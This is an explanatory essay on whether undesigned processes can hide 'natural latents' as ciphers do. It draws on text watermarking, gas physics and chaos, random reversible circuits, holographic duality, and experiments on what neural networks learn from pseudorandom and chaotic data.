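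Dathathri and colleagues reported in October 2024 that Google was using SynthID to watermark text in Gemini and Gemini Advanced. SynthID also covers other media, and Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026) still includes text in the family. The totals Google announced in May 2026 exclude text and cover over 100 billion images and videos and the equivalent of 60,000 years of audio. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Eleven Labs, And More To Adopt Google’s SynthID Watermarking Technology* (2026) gives these totals and reports that several other companies are adopting SynthID.

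Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 also watermark all the text they generate, worldwide, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. So far, only certain organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, can use the detector. Anthropic calls the watermark imperceptible but doesn't describe the algorithm, so outsiders can't judge whether it is also undetectable in Christ and colleagues' sense. The change follows from the European Union's AI Act, which requires machine-readable marks on generated content. According to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*, systems already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Watermarked text is therefore likely to become much more common, under many different keys.

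### Latents with an owner

Nearly all web traffic is encrypted, so the cryptographic counterexamples are not rare. They are weaker evidence against the theory, though, because a designer put each of these latents into the data and kept a key. The server that holds the key to a hidden page needs only ordinary computing power to read it from both transmissions. The agents who can't share the latent are the ones the designer meant to exclude, and they lose nothing they could have used to predict the data. Wentworth and Lorell's examples, such as the bias of a die or the temperature of a gas, are variables that nobody has tried to hide.

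Hiding content takes surprisingly little machinery, so it might happen by accident. The AES cipher with a 128-bit key repeats a simple mixing step ten times, and a process doesn't need to be intelligent to do that. Even web encryption, which specialists designed, leaves packet sizes visible, and SynthID-Text leaves a trace in repeated contexts. But these gaps are compromises to reduce bandwidth, delay or computation, so they aren't evidence that hiding the content itself is difficult.

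The known cases are also a biased sample. People know that two ciphertexts contain the same page because the server's operator can decrypt both, and they know about a watermark because its owner has a detector. If a process without a designer hid a latent equally well, nobody would have a key to reveal it, and the data would look like noise. Designed cases would therefore make up most of any list of known examples, even if undesigned ones were common.

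## A gas in equilibrium and other physical scrambling

Heat is the most familiar source of noise in nature, so a gas is a good place to look for a latent that nobody deliberately hid. But a gas is also the standard example of a system with an obvious natural latent, its temperature.

Two separate cubic millimetres of air in a still room each contain about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules, whose average kinetic energy gives the temperature. For N molecules, this average fluctuates by a fraction of about √(2/(3N)), here about 5 parts in a billion, so either sample determines the temperature to within two millionths of a degree. With only 100 molecules, the error would be about 25 degrees. Given the temperature, the motions of the molecules in one sample reveal practically nothing about those in the other, so the temperature is very nearly a natural latent between them. (The density is also part of the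 latent if the observer doesn't already know it.) If the observables are instead the states of one isolated gas at two different times, the latent is the total energy, which collisions don't change.

### What exact data would show

In classical mechanics, the exact positions and velocities of all the molecules at noon determine where every molecule will be at one o'clock. Let X1 be the microstate at noon and X2 the microstate an hour later. The energy is still redundant, but it no longer mediates, because X1 determines X2 completely and the energy gives very little information about it. For an unbounded observer with exact data, the natural latent is the whole microstate.

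This resembles the one-way permutation, where X and f(X) also determine each other. But the motion of a gas is easy to run backwards. An observer who knows the microstate at one o'clock can reverse every velocity, apply the same laws for an hour, and reverse the velocities again to get the microstate at noon.

Real observers find the temperature instead, and Wentworth explains why in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an AXRP podcast interview. Nobody can measure the starting positions exactly, and collisions quickly amplify the error. Only a few quantities, such as the energy, are unaffected by this amplification, so they are all an observer can predict about the gas much later from an early measurement.

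Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objects that in a deterministic world it isn't obvious why anyone should have to use probabilities. Chaos seems to make the puzzle worse, because if a slight shift in one ball's position changes everything that happens afterwards, then all of those later events are a sensitive record of where the ball was.

Wentworth answers that the loss occurs between the world and the observer. Different states of the world always lead to different later states, but many of them give the same reading on a given ruler. An observer is also part of the world and has far too few atoms to hold a record of all the others. He illustrates the record that chaos leaves with a later bit that is the XOR of a hundred earlier ones. An observer can't learn anything about one of the earlier bits from it without knowing the other ninety-nine.

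### How fast errors grow

The amplification is easy to calculate for a row of billiard balls. Suppose their centres are 11 ball-widths apart, and a player aims the cue ball along the row with a small error of θ radians. Its path passes about 11θ ball-widths from the centre of the next ball, so at impact the line between the two centres is tilted by about 11θ from that path. The struck ball moves off along this line, to the other side of the row. Its direction is therefore wrong by about 11θ − θ = 10θ, and each further collision multiplies the error by ten again.

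If the aim is off by a billionth of a radian, the cue ball is off by less than a nanometre when it reaches the first ball. The eighth ball's direction is wrong by a tenth of a radian, and it misses the ninth. Each extra decimal digit of accuracy in the aim adds only one more collision.

A molecule of air travels nearly 200 times its own width between collisions, so any error in its predicted path grows roughly a hundredfold with each collision. It collides about seven billion times a second. Even a measurement accurate to 20 digits, far better than any real instrument's, would be useless for predicting its path after about ten collisions, or less than two nanoseconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) calls this property sensitive dependence.

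In a textbook model called the baker's map, we can count exactly how much information leaves an observer's view. Its state consists of two endless strings of random bits, x and y. At each step, the first bit of x moves to the front of y. Moving the bit back reverses the step, so no information is destroyed. Suppose an observer can read only the first ten bits of each string. After three steps, 17 of the original 20 bits are still in view. After t steps, the early and late observations have 20 − t bits in common, and these bits are an exact natural latent between them.

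After 20 steps, the observations have nothing in common. An unbounded observer has no advantage over a bounded one, because the later observation consists entirely of bits that neither could see earlier. Reading a thousand times as many bits would only delay this to 20,000 steps.

We can add an energy to the system as a label E that appears in every observation and never changes. After 20 steps, E alone is the natural latent for both bounded and unbounded observers. In this model, the latent depends on how precise the data are, not on computing power. Temperature is a robust example of a natural latent largely for the same reason. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) similarly argues that chaos makes some forecasts impossible "even using arbitrary intelligence".

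### Precision, size and hardness

Besides imprecise measurement, the number of molecules makes a gas hard to predict. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and recording their positions and velocities at eight bytes per number would fill about a trillion one-terabyte drives. These molecules collide about 10³² times a second. A computer that calculated 10¹⁸ collisions a second would need nearly three million years to simulate one second of the gas, even if it kept too few digits to track the molecules' chaotic motion.

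This is a huge amount of work, but it isn't hard in the cryptographic sense. Twice as many molecules have twice as many collisions. The program has to keep more digits the longer it runs, but their number grows only in proportion to the time simulated. The total work is therefore polynomial in the number of molecules, the length of the simulation and the accuracy of the result. Given exact data, an efficient algorithm can compute the later state from the earlier one or the earlier from the later, so a gas is not by itself a cryptographic counterexample. (Molecules really obey quantum mechanics, which nobody knows how to simulate efficiently on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer could do it in polynomial time.)

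A 128-bit key, by contrast, fits on one line of text, and each extra bit doubles the work of searching for it.

| Obstacle | Does unlimited computing help? | What doubles the work |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise measurement | no | no amount of work is enough |
| Number of molecules | yes | twice as many molecules |
| Cryptographic hardness | yes | one more bit of key |

Colliding balls can also present the cryptographic obstacle if someone arranges them to. In 1982 Fredkin and Toffoli showed that ideal balls bouncing off each other and off fixed mirrors can carry out any computation, so a suitable table could encrypt messages with AES. Someone who saw only some of the balls at the end would have to break the encryption to recover the message. But someone has to design such a table, and even a tiny error in aim would ruin the computation. To find out whether nature hides information this way,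 we need to know what collisions do when nobody has arranged them.

### Random collisions between bits

A random reversible circuit is a simple model of such collisions. Its state is a string of n bits that anyone can read exactly, without measurement error. Each step, or gate, applies a random permutation to the eight possible values of three randomly chosen bits. Every gate is reversible, so the whole circuit is a permutation of the n-bit strings.

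In 1996 Gowers proved that these circuits produce approximately k-wise independent permutations, meaning that for any k different inputs, the k outputs are distributed almost exactly like k different strings chosen at random. *Faster Mixing of Higher-Dimensional Random Reversible Circuits* (2024) describes such a permutation as secure against attackers with unlimited computing power who see its outputs on only k inputs, all chosen in advance. This guarantee needs no unproved assumption.

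Later work has greatly reduced the number of gates the proofs require. For 128 bits and k = 4, Gowers's bound is around 10¹⁷ gates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound in *More Efficient k-wise Independent Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits via log-Sobolev Inequalities* (2024) grows like nk log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. For an error of 2⁻⁴⁰, this comes to about 20,000 gates, with the same factors ignored.

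*Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves similar results for bits that interact only with their neighbours, as colliding molecules do. When many gates act at once, the number of rounds needed for any fixed k grows roughly in proportion to n for bits in a line, and like √n for bits on a square grid. Both rates are the best possible, because in each round a bit can influence only the bits close to it. So thorough mixing doesn't require a carefully designed arrangement of gates.

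The guarantee covers only k outputs, though, and k cannot be very large. There are 341,376 ways to choose three bits out of 128 and 40,320 ways to permute their values, so describing a gate takes about 34 bits. A circuit of a million gates therefore contains at most 34 million random bits. Since k outputs of a truly random permutation contain about 128 × k bits, the circuit can be k-wise independent only up to about k = 263,000. An unbounded observer who has seen many more outputs than this can search for a circuit that fits them, much as Shannon's codebreaker can find the key once the ciphertext is longer than the unicity distance.

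### A latent that nobody put there

Random circuits would provide a natural latent without a designer if a stronger claim is true. Gowers conjectured that a long enough random reversible circuit is a pseudorandom permutation, meaning no efficient observer can distinguish it from a truly random permutation, however many outputs the observer has time to examine.

Suppose an unknown circuit of a million gates is run on the numbers 1 to 2,000,000, written as 128-bit strings. X1 is the list of the first million outputs, and X2 is the list of the rest. Given the circuit, both lists are constants, so the circuit mediates exactly between them. If different circuits behave like unrelated permutations, either list is long enough to identify the permutation the circuit computes. For an unbounded observer, that permutation is then a natural latent of up to 34 million bits. If Gowers's conjecture holds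 for circuits of this size, a bounded observer sees two million unrelated strings and needs no latent.

This works like the pseudorandom seed, with a random arrangement of collisions in place of the seed. The observer must not know the arrangement, because an observer who knew every gate could run the circuit, just as one with exact data can apply the laws of motion to a gas. The closest physical counterpart would be a material whose random impurities determine how signals scatter inside it.

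The conjecture is still open. Proving it would be a major result because, according to *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes* (Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba, 2026), a proof would imply that one-way functions exist. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (2024) proves the weaker claim that if one-way functions exist, some distribution over reversible circuits is computationally secure. But a cryptographer may have to choose that distribution, so this result is little evidence about what happens by chance.

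### Good mixing is not enough

It would be convenient if statistical mixing implied computational security. A simple family of permutations shows that three-wise independence doesn't. Let each output bit be the XOR of some of the input bits, possibly flipped, and choose the combinations at random so that the whole map is reversible. Any three different inputs then go to three random different outputs. But for any inputs a, b and c,

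f(a XOR b XOR c) = f(a) XOR f(b) XOR f(c),

so an observer can expose the pattern with four queries. Circuits whose gates act on only two bits at a time always have this form, which is why the random circuits need gates on three.

In 2004 Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured that four-wise independence is sufficient, provided the permutation comes from many independent steps in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. Two-wise independence already defeats linear and differential cryptanalysis, two of the main attacks on real ciphers. Gay and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that every known efficient attack fails once four-wise independence holds.

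By the end of that year, Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro (2025) had refuted the conjecture in *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly*. They constructed local random steps whose composition is approximately k-wise independent for any fixed k but is not a pseudorandom permutation. Because these steps are contrived, the result does not refute Gowers's own conjecture about fully random gates. But proofs of k-wise independence for small k are no longer enough to support that conjecture.

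The better evidence is that nobody has found an efficient attack on long random circuits, and that practical ciphers such as AES also get their security by repeating simple reversible steps. Both are good reasons to expect this kind of scrambling to hide information, but they don't prove that it does.

### Reasons for coincidences

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a conjecture about the circuits that *do* have a surprising pattern. It starts from another idea of Gowers's, that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, we would expect someone to be able to explain why.

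Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise statement about reversible circuits on 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs of this kind, and a random permutation would send each of them to such an output with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that it never happens is therefore about

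(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, this is about one in 10⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient checker that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, and accepts every circuit with the property when given the right advice, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. If 99% became 100%, the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt this. The 99% version lets the checker accept some circuits that lack the property, so the advice can be a plausible reason instead of a proof. A later post, *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, argues that, with one further plausible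 assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

The Alignment Research Center wants to know whether the behaviour of trained neural networks always has an explanation in their internal structure. It says that if the conjecture turned out false, it might lose faith in that idea and change its research direction.

For natural latents, the conjecture is encouraging but limited. It would mean that a striking regularity in a circuit always has a reason that is easy to check, but that reason might still be infeasible to find. The output of a pseudorandom generator also has a short explanation, the seed, which is easy to check but infeasible to find. The conjecture also assumes that the checker can see every gate, while the observer with two lists of outputs sees none of them.

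### Scrambling in quantum systems

Real collisions are quantum mechanical, and the corresponding model is a random quantum circuit, in which each gate acts on two quantum bits, or qubits. The quantum counterpart of k-wise independence is a unitary t-design. No experiment that uses a circuit drawn from a t-design at most t times can distinguish it from a completely random quantum evolution. Baer and Haah (2026), in *Random unitary circuits with constant spectral gap*, proved that random gates between neighbouring qubits in a system of n qubits reach an approximate t-design after a number of rounds proportional to nt.

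Here too, a process can mix well without looking random to every efficient observer. Dujmovic and colleagues (2026) study circuits made mostly of Clifford gates, a restricted set whose effects an ordinary computer can track efficiently, with a non-Clifford gate about once every n² steps. For any fixed t, these circuits become approximate t-designs with negligible error. Yet an efficient quantum test can recognise them after a number of uses that grows only like log² n, because the rare non-Clifford gates leave much of the Clifford structure intact. This refutes the quantum version of the 2004 conjecture.

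Dujmovic and colleagues also construct circuits that match a random evolution much more closely. Physicists would call these circuits maximally scrambling, but an efficient test can still recognise them. The circuits act simply on one particular input state, which the test uses repeatedly. This weakness is deliberately built in, so the example doesn't show that natural systems have one, but it does show that maximal scrambling alone doesn't rule out structure that an efficient experiment could find. They present this as a warning about models of black holes. They conjecture that independent *local* gates which scramble equally well are always pseudorandom.

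Most isolated systems, such as a gas, also differ from these circuits because their laws stay the same, whereas the circuits apply a new random gate at every step. Dujmovic and colleagues report a 2025 result by Cui and others that an efficient experiment can always distinguish the evolution of a system with fixed, local laws from a random one, however long the system evolves. Conservation of energy is one regularity that such a system must keep.

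A gas may still have hidden structure alongside the visible kind. Its energy might be like the label B attached to the two halves of a generator's output, which everyone could read but which didn't reveal the seed. The proved results on random circuits don't establish whether the rest of a gas's state is hidden in this stronger sense.

Quantum hiding may also need weaker assumptions than classical hiding. Dujmovic and colleagues cite strong evidence from Kretschmer that pseudorandom quantum evolutions could exist even if one-way functions did not.

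### Two descriptions of one space

Theorists have taken the comparison between physics and cryptography furthest in work on black holes. That work relies on holographic duality, which Maldacena proposed in 1997. The duality relates a theory of gravity in a curved space, called the bulk, to a quantum theory without gravity on the boundary of that space. A translation called the dictionary is supposed to match every state of the bulk with a state of the boundary.

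The two descriptions are therefore like X and f(X). They carry the same information, but one may be harder to compute from the other than the reverse. The duality is an unproved conjecture with much supporting evidence, and the space in its best-understood form has a different overall shape from our universe.

In 2019 Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani argued that computing the dictionary is sometimes infeasible. They considered a wormhole that joins two black holes. Its volume keeps growing for an exponentially long time, while everything a simple measurement can detect on the boundary settles down much sooner. Susskind had suggested that the volume corresponds to the complexity of the boundary state, roughly the number of quantum gates needed to prepare it.

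Bouland, Fefferman and Vazirani described how to prepare boundary states much like a block cipher does, alternating natural scrambling with small disturbances that depend on a secret key. If this cipher is secure, no efficient experiment on the boundary can estimate the state's complexity. But an observer inside the bulk should be able to tell a large wormhole from a small one. They concluded that either the dictionary takes exponential time to compute, or a quantum computer cannot efficiently simulate quantum gravity.

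This conclusion assumes that a new cipher is secure, which doesn't follow from the existence of one-way functions. They also acknowledge that the volume is measurable only in a general sense that doesn't correspond to a physical observer's experiment.

Susskind's reply, *Horizons Protect Church-Turing* (2020), accepts much of the argument. An observer who falls into the black hole could quickly learn the answer to an infeasible calculation, but could never send it back out. He proposes limiting the usual thesis, that a quantum computer can efficiently work out whatever any physical process can, to observers who still have access to the boundary. If he is right, two observers with identical computers could have different natural latents because they are in different places, much as a key holder and an eavesdropper have different ones because only one of them knows the key.

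Later work replaced the new cipher with standard assumptions. In *Quantum Pseudoentanglement* (2022), Aaronson, Bouland and colleagues study entanglement, the correlation between parts of a quantum system. The two halves of a random 1,000-qubit state share about 499 bits of entanglement, out of a maximum of 500. Aaronson and colleagues instead build a state by superposing only a pseudorandom selection of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible bit strings, each with a pseudorandom sign. A superposition of M strings has at most log₂ M bits of entanglement, so a selection of 2¹⁰⁰ strings has at most 100.

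If some one-way functions are secure against quantum computers, then some n-qubit states with little entanglement provably look random to every efficient experiment, even one with many copies. An observer with unlimited computing power and enough copies could tell them apart from random states by measuring the entanglement. As n grows, the entanglement can be as low as just above log n bits. Below that, an efficient comparison of two copies would reveal the difference.

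In holographic duality, the entanglement between two parts of the boundary is proportional to the area of a surface in the bulk, according to a formula by Ryu and Takayanagi. In 2024 Akers, Bouland and colleagues constructed families of states whose entanglement approximately fits this formula for different geometries, but which no efficient experiment can tell apart. Someone with an unknown boundary state in a quantum computer might therefore be unable to work out the shape of the space it describes. This theorem again depends on cryptographic assumptions and concerns idealised systems of qubits. Nobody has shown that these states describe a space in a full holographic theory.

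Engelhardt, Folkestad and colleagues argued in the same year that gravity can disguise entanglement only when a black hole is present, at least when the bulk is close to an ordinary classical space. They found that states with disguised entanglement in such spaces have a characteristic bulge in their geometry, known as a python's lunch, which always lies behind an event horizon.

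## What trained neural networks recover

Nobody knows whether undesigned processes hide latents as well as ciphers do. Experiments can at least show what learners recover when the experimenter knows what the data contain. A neural network is more limited than a bounded observer because it can use only the algorithms that its training finds.

Finzi and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind to estimate epiplexity, their measure of structure. They couldn't search all programs for the best model of a dataset, so they trained transformers of different sizes and picked the one that gave the shortest total description. For their simpler estimate, they track a network's prediction error, or loss, during training and add up how far it lies above the final loss at each point. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls almost at once, so both give a small total.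 A long, gradual decline gives a large one. For a slower but more rigorous estimate, they train a student network on data from a teacher network and add up the differences between the two networks' predictions. The simpler estimate was usually several times larger, but the two estimates mostly ranked the datasets alike.

### Structure that looks like noise

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a rule that sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues gave transformers a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 flips every cell and shifts the row along at each step, and the networks learned it quickly. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel and collide. The loss on this rule kept falling as training continued, and the estimated structure was high. On rule 30 the networks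 made no progress and predicted the last row no better than if it were random, although the first row determines it exactly and an ordinary program can compute it with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates.

With only eight steps of rule 30, a network predicted the later row as well as possible. Predicting the earlier row from the later one left a persistent gap. Finzi and colleagues describe rule 30 as believed to be one-way, but eight steps are easy to undo when the row is a ring, as it was in this experiment. The rule is

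new = left XOR (centre OR right),

so

left = new XOR (centre OR right).

Anyone who has the later row can guess two neighbouring cells of the earlier one and use the second formula to fill in the rest, moving left around the ring. A guess works only if continuing all the way around gives the same two cells again. There are four possible guesses, so each row has at most four predecessors, and going back eight steps gives at most 4⁸ = 65,536 candidates, however long the row is. The network therefore failed at a task that a bounded observer can do easily.

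In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a 32-cell row four steps ahead under rule 30, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The networks reached the best possible loss, one bit per hidden cell, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This is consistent with trying every combination of hidden values, which is feasible for five cells but not for a 128-bit seed.

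The networks recovered hidden variables much more easily when those variables left a statistical trace. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols in which the current symbol sets the probabilities for the next, and hid some of those probabilities. The networks learned to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence, much as an observer estimates the bias of a die from its rolls, and again came close to the best possible loss.

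They also tested chaotic motion with the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions trace a butterfly-shaped figure. The network received a starting point to 10 bits of precision and had to predict the position 30 Lyapunov times later. A Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, so the prediction loses log₂ 2.7, or about 1.4, bits of precision in each one. Ten bits therefore last only about seven Lyapunov times. Having the starting point did not improve the network's predictions, but the network did learn the butterfly shape. As with the gas, the data never contained the missing information, so more computing power would have helped very little.

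### The same games in two orders

Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers on records of chess games. One version of the data put the moves before the final position, and the other put them after it. Both versions contain the same information. Working out the final position from the moves only requires applying them in order, but a network given the position first has to infer how the game might have reached it.

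With enough computation, the networks that saw the position first had a higher loss but learned more structure. After further training on new tasks, they were better than the other networks at judging which side was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles. With little computation, the order made little difference. Two learners can thus learn different models from identical information, which no measure of information that ignores order can predict.

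### Generators that transformers can learn

A linear congruential generator produces each number by multiplying the previous one by a, adding c and taking the remainder after division by m. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi et al., 2025) tested whether transformers could continue such a sequence for values of a and c that never occurred in training. For m = 2,048, a transformer with one layer and a single attention head could do so. When the values of m were also new, at least three layers were needed.

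These generators are weak because their low binary digits follow short cycles. In the earlier example, with a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, the sequence runs 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9. The numbers alternate between odd and even, and their remainders when divided by 4 repeat the pattern 1, 0, 3, 2. More generally, if m is a power of two and the generator visits every value before repeating, the k-th binary digit from the right repeats every 2ᵏ steps.

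Tao and colleagues found that the network exploits these cycles. It copies the low digits from the number that appeared N positions earlier, where N is the largest power of two that fits in the sequence so far, and computes the high digits from other earlier numbers. Its accuracy jumps each time the length of the sequence reaches a power of two. Although the network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, without its digits, it learned to group the numbers by their remainders when divided by 2, 4 and higher powers of two. When m was new, one attention head picked out the largest numbers so far to estimate m.

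These remainders are natural latents. For example, over eight steps the generator adds 8 times an odd number. For an observer who knows m but not a or c, if c is equally likely to be any odd number, then so is the number multiplied by 8, whatever the first output was. The later output therefore has the same last three binary digits as the earlier one, the opposite fourth-to-last digit, and random digits elsewhere. The remainder on division by 16, with the fourth-to-last digit flipped in one of the outputs, is an exact natural latent between them, and anyone can compute it from either output. The network's internal groups correspond to these latents.

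An algebraist still needs far less data than the network. The first three outputs above, 1, 8 and 11, differ by 7 and then by 3. Multiplying 7 by the multiplier must give 3 modulo 16, so the multiplier is 5, and c follows. If m is known, three outputs are always enough for a generator of this kind, but the network needed more as m grew.

In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained transformers on the output of permuted congruential generators. These generators keep the number from a linear generator hidden and output a version scrambled with shifts, XORs and rotations. NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work, uses one by default. The largest model had about 52 million weights and trained on 4.2 million sequences.

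| Generator | Largest m | Layers | Accuracy required | Numbers needed in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, m seen in training | 2³² | 2 | 100% | grows like m^0.25 |
| Linear, new m | 2¹⁶ | 6 | 60% | grows like m^0.24 to m^0.33 |
| Permuted | 2²² | 4 | 90% | about ½√m |

Even when a linear generator with m = 2¹⁶ revealed only one binary digit of each number, a network could predict the next digit with 95% accuracy by the 256th position. Networks trained on permuted generators grouped outputs by their runs of zeros, and rotating the digits didn't change the grouping. But at m = 2²⁰, training from scratch stalled within the available budget. A network succeeded only after starting from one already trained on a smaller generator, so the architecture could represent the latent even though training from scratch didn't find it.

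NumPy's generator has a 128-bit state. If the ½√m rule still held, a network would need about 2⁶³ (9 × 10¹⁸) outputs. Tao and Barkeshli cite an attack by Bouillaguet and others that, given the multiplier, recovers the seed from 64 outputs in up to 20,000 hours of processor time. Here too, a feasible algorithm finds a latent that networks trained this way would probably miss.

The Mersenne Twister, another common generator, has a similar weakness, because each new number depends on only three earlier ones. *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) describes a neural network that learned exactly this algebraic rule. A transformer in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) predicted the generator's outputs with 70% to 80% accuracy.

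### Cryptographic generators and ciphers

Designers of these weak generators aim for speed and good results on standard statistical tests. No trained network of feasible size should be able to predict a cryptographic generator, because a network that could would be an efficient test for distinguishing the generator's output from random bits.

So far, neural networks have succeeded only against weakened ciphers. According to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), networks can detect patterns in the output of the cipher SIMON after 13 rounds of mixing, but the full cipher has at least 32. Networks found usable information about messages in AES ciphertexts when AES ran in a mode that always gives identical blocks the same ciphertext, but not when the encryption included fresh randomness.

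Larger networks may not help because, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold, a small network can produce data that a much larger one has no feasible way to learn. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes Naor and Reingold's proof that, if factoring is hard, circuits with five layers of majority gates can compute functions that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, even if it chooses the examples itself. A majority gate outputs whichever value most of its inputs have. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes a related result, under a different cryptographic assumption, for networks with a single hidden layer.

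A language model can instead attack a cipher by reading its design and writing a program to break it. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on this task, and they broke between 65% and 86% of 49 designs that already had known practical attacks. Full AES, which has ten rounds, remains out of reach. The best known attacks take about 2¹⁶ steps against five rounds, 2⁴⁰ against six and 2⁹⁹ against seven. A laptop could instantly recover a latent hidden by five rounds, but no existing computer could recover one hidden by seven.

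### Words and shared representations

Most of what people and networks learn is much easier to find. A child can learn a new word from a few examples. If the child learns from each example only whether an object counts as a dog, that is at most one bit, so ten examples can single out one of at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible meanings. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to divide a thousand objects into dogs and everything else, so the child must have ruled out nearly all of them before hearing the word. Natural latents would explain how, if the plausible meanings are variables that the child has already noticed in many places and that other speakers notice too.

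Researchers can use neural networks to test whether separate learners find the same structure in data. In 2024 Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises it as the claim that networks represent data more and more alike as they get larger, even when some process images and others text, which suggests that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers test this by giving two networks matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions, and checking whether both represent the same items as similar. For example, an image network and a text network might both place a husky closer to a wolf than to a teapot.

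*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that vision and language models still represent items similarly after correcting for chance, both in which items are close neighbours and in the wider arrangement. This similarity generally increases with model size, but it is much weaker when the distances themselves must match.

The correction matters because some measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Suppose two networks each describe 1,000 pictures with 1,000 random numbers per picture. For each of the second network's numbers, some weighted sum of the first network's numbers can then match it exactly on all 1,000 pictures. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the reported convergence may partly be spurious correlation of this general kind, and that even real convergence wouldn't show that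 there is a single underlying reality.

Networks may also be similar because engineers build them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones. Among the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and the shared statistics of language.

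Those statistics come from people, who wrote the text and decided what to photograph. An image model and a language model may both distinguish dogs from wolves because people do. Comparing networks with brains does not fully remove this problem. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats images, text and brain activity as three views of one reality, but human brains also produced the text. The experiments on number generators avoid human descriptions, and the networks still found the binary digits that are mathematically shared. These experiments are a small example of learners discovering unlabelled natural latents, though all the networks were transformers.

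On balance, the evidence supports some convergence, but no precise claim about how much. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) similarly concludes that most results show some convergence in some models trained for similar tasks.

### Agreement about what is visible

Even perfect convergence would not show how many latents the learners had missed. CIFAR-5M, one of the datasets that Finzi and colleagues used, is a large collection of small pictures generated by another neural network. They estimate that more than 99% of its information is random. But software normally makes random choices with a pseudorandom generator, so an unbounded observer could probably trace much of this noise to a seed. Pictures from the same run would then share the seed as well as visible features.

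Two networks trained on these pictures could agree completely about cats and ships, but both would miss the seed. They would agree just as much if the software had used truly random bits instead, so we can't tell from their agreement which kind of randomness produced the pictures. Although convergence is evidence that visible natural latents are common, we can't infer from it that hidden ones are rare.

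One can reply that structure no learner detects doesn't affect their concepts. Neither network has a concept of the seed, so there is nothing to translate, and they predict equally well. This is a good answer for learners of similar ability and knowledge, because a theory of how they come to share concepts can leave out whatever none of them can detect.

The reply is weaker when one learner has much more computing power. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict rule 54 over 64 steps, either directly or by writing out intermediate rows. With less computation, direct prediction worked better, and its estimated structure grew as the networks apparently learned more about the travelling patterns and their collisions. Above a certain amount of computation, writing out every fourth row suddenly worked better and the estimated structure dropped sharply, probably because the network was just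 applying the rule. The stronger learner no longer needed the concepts that the weaker one relied on, though it could still recover them because the patterns are visible in the rows.

With a cipher, the weaker learner may be unable to recover what the stronger one finds. Two of the models that Fluri and colleagues tested, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, independently discovered the same attack on SpoC, an encryption scheme entered in a public competition for new standards. The attack recovers the 128-bit key after two queries to a system that holds it, and Fluri and colleagues know of no earlier report of it. An observer who knows the attack can obtain the key and read messages whose ciphertexts look like noise to an observer who doesn't.
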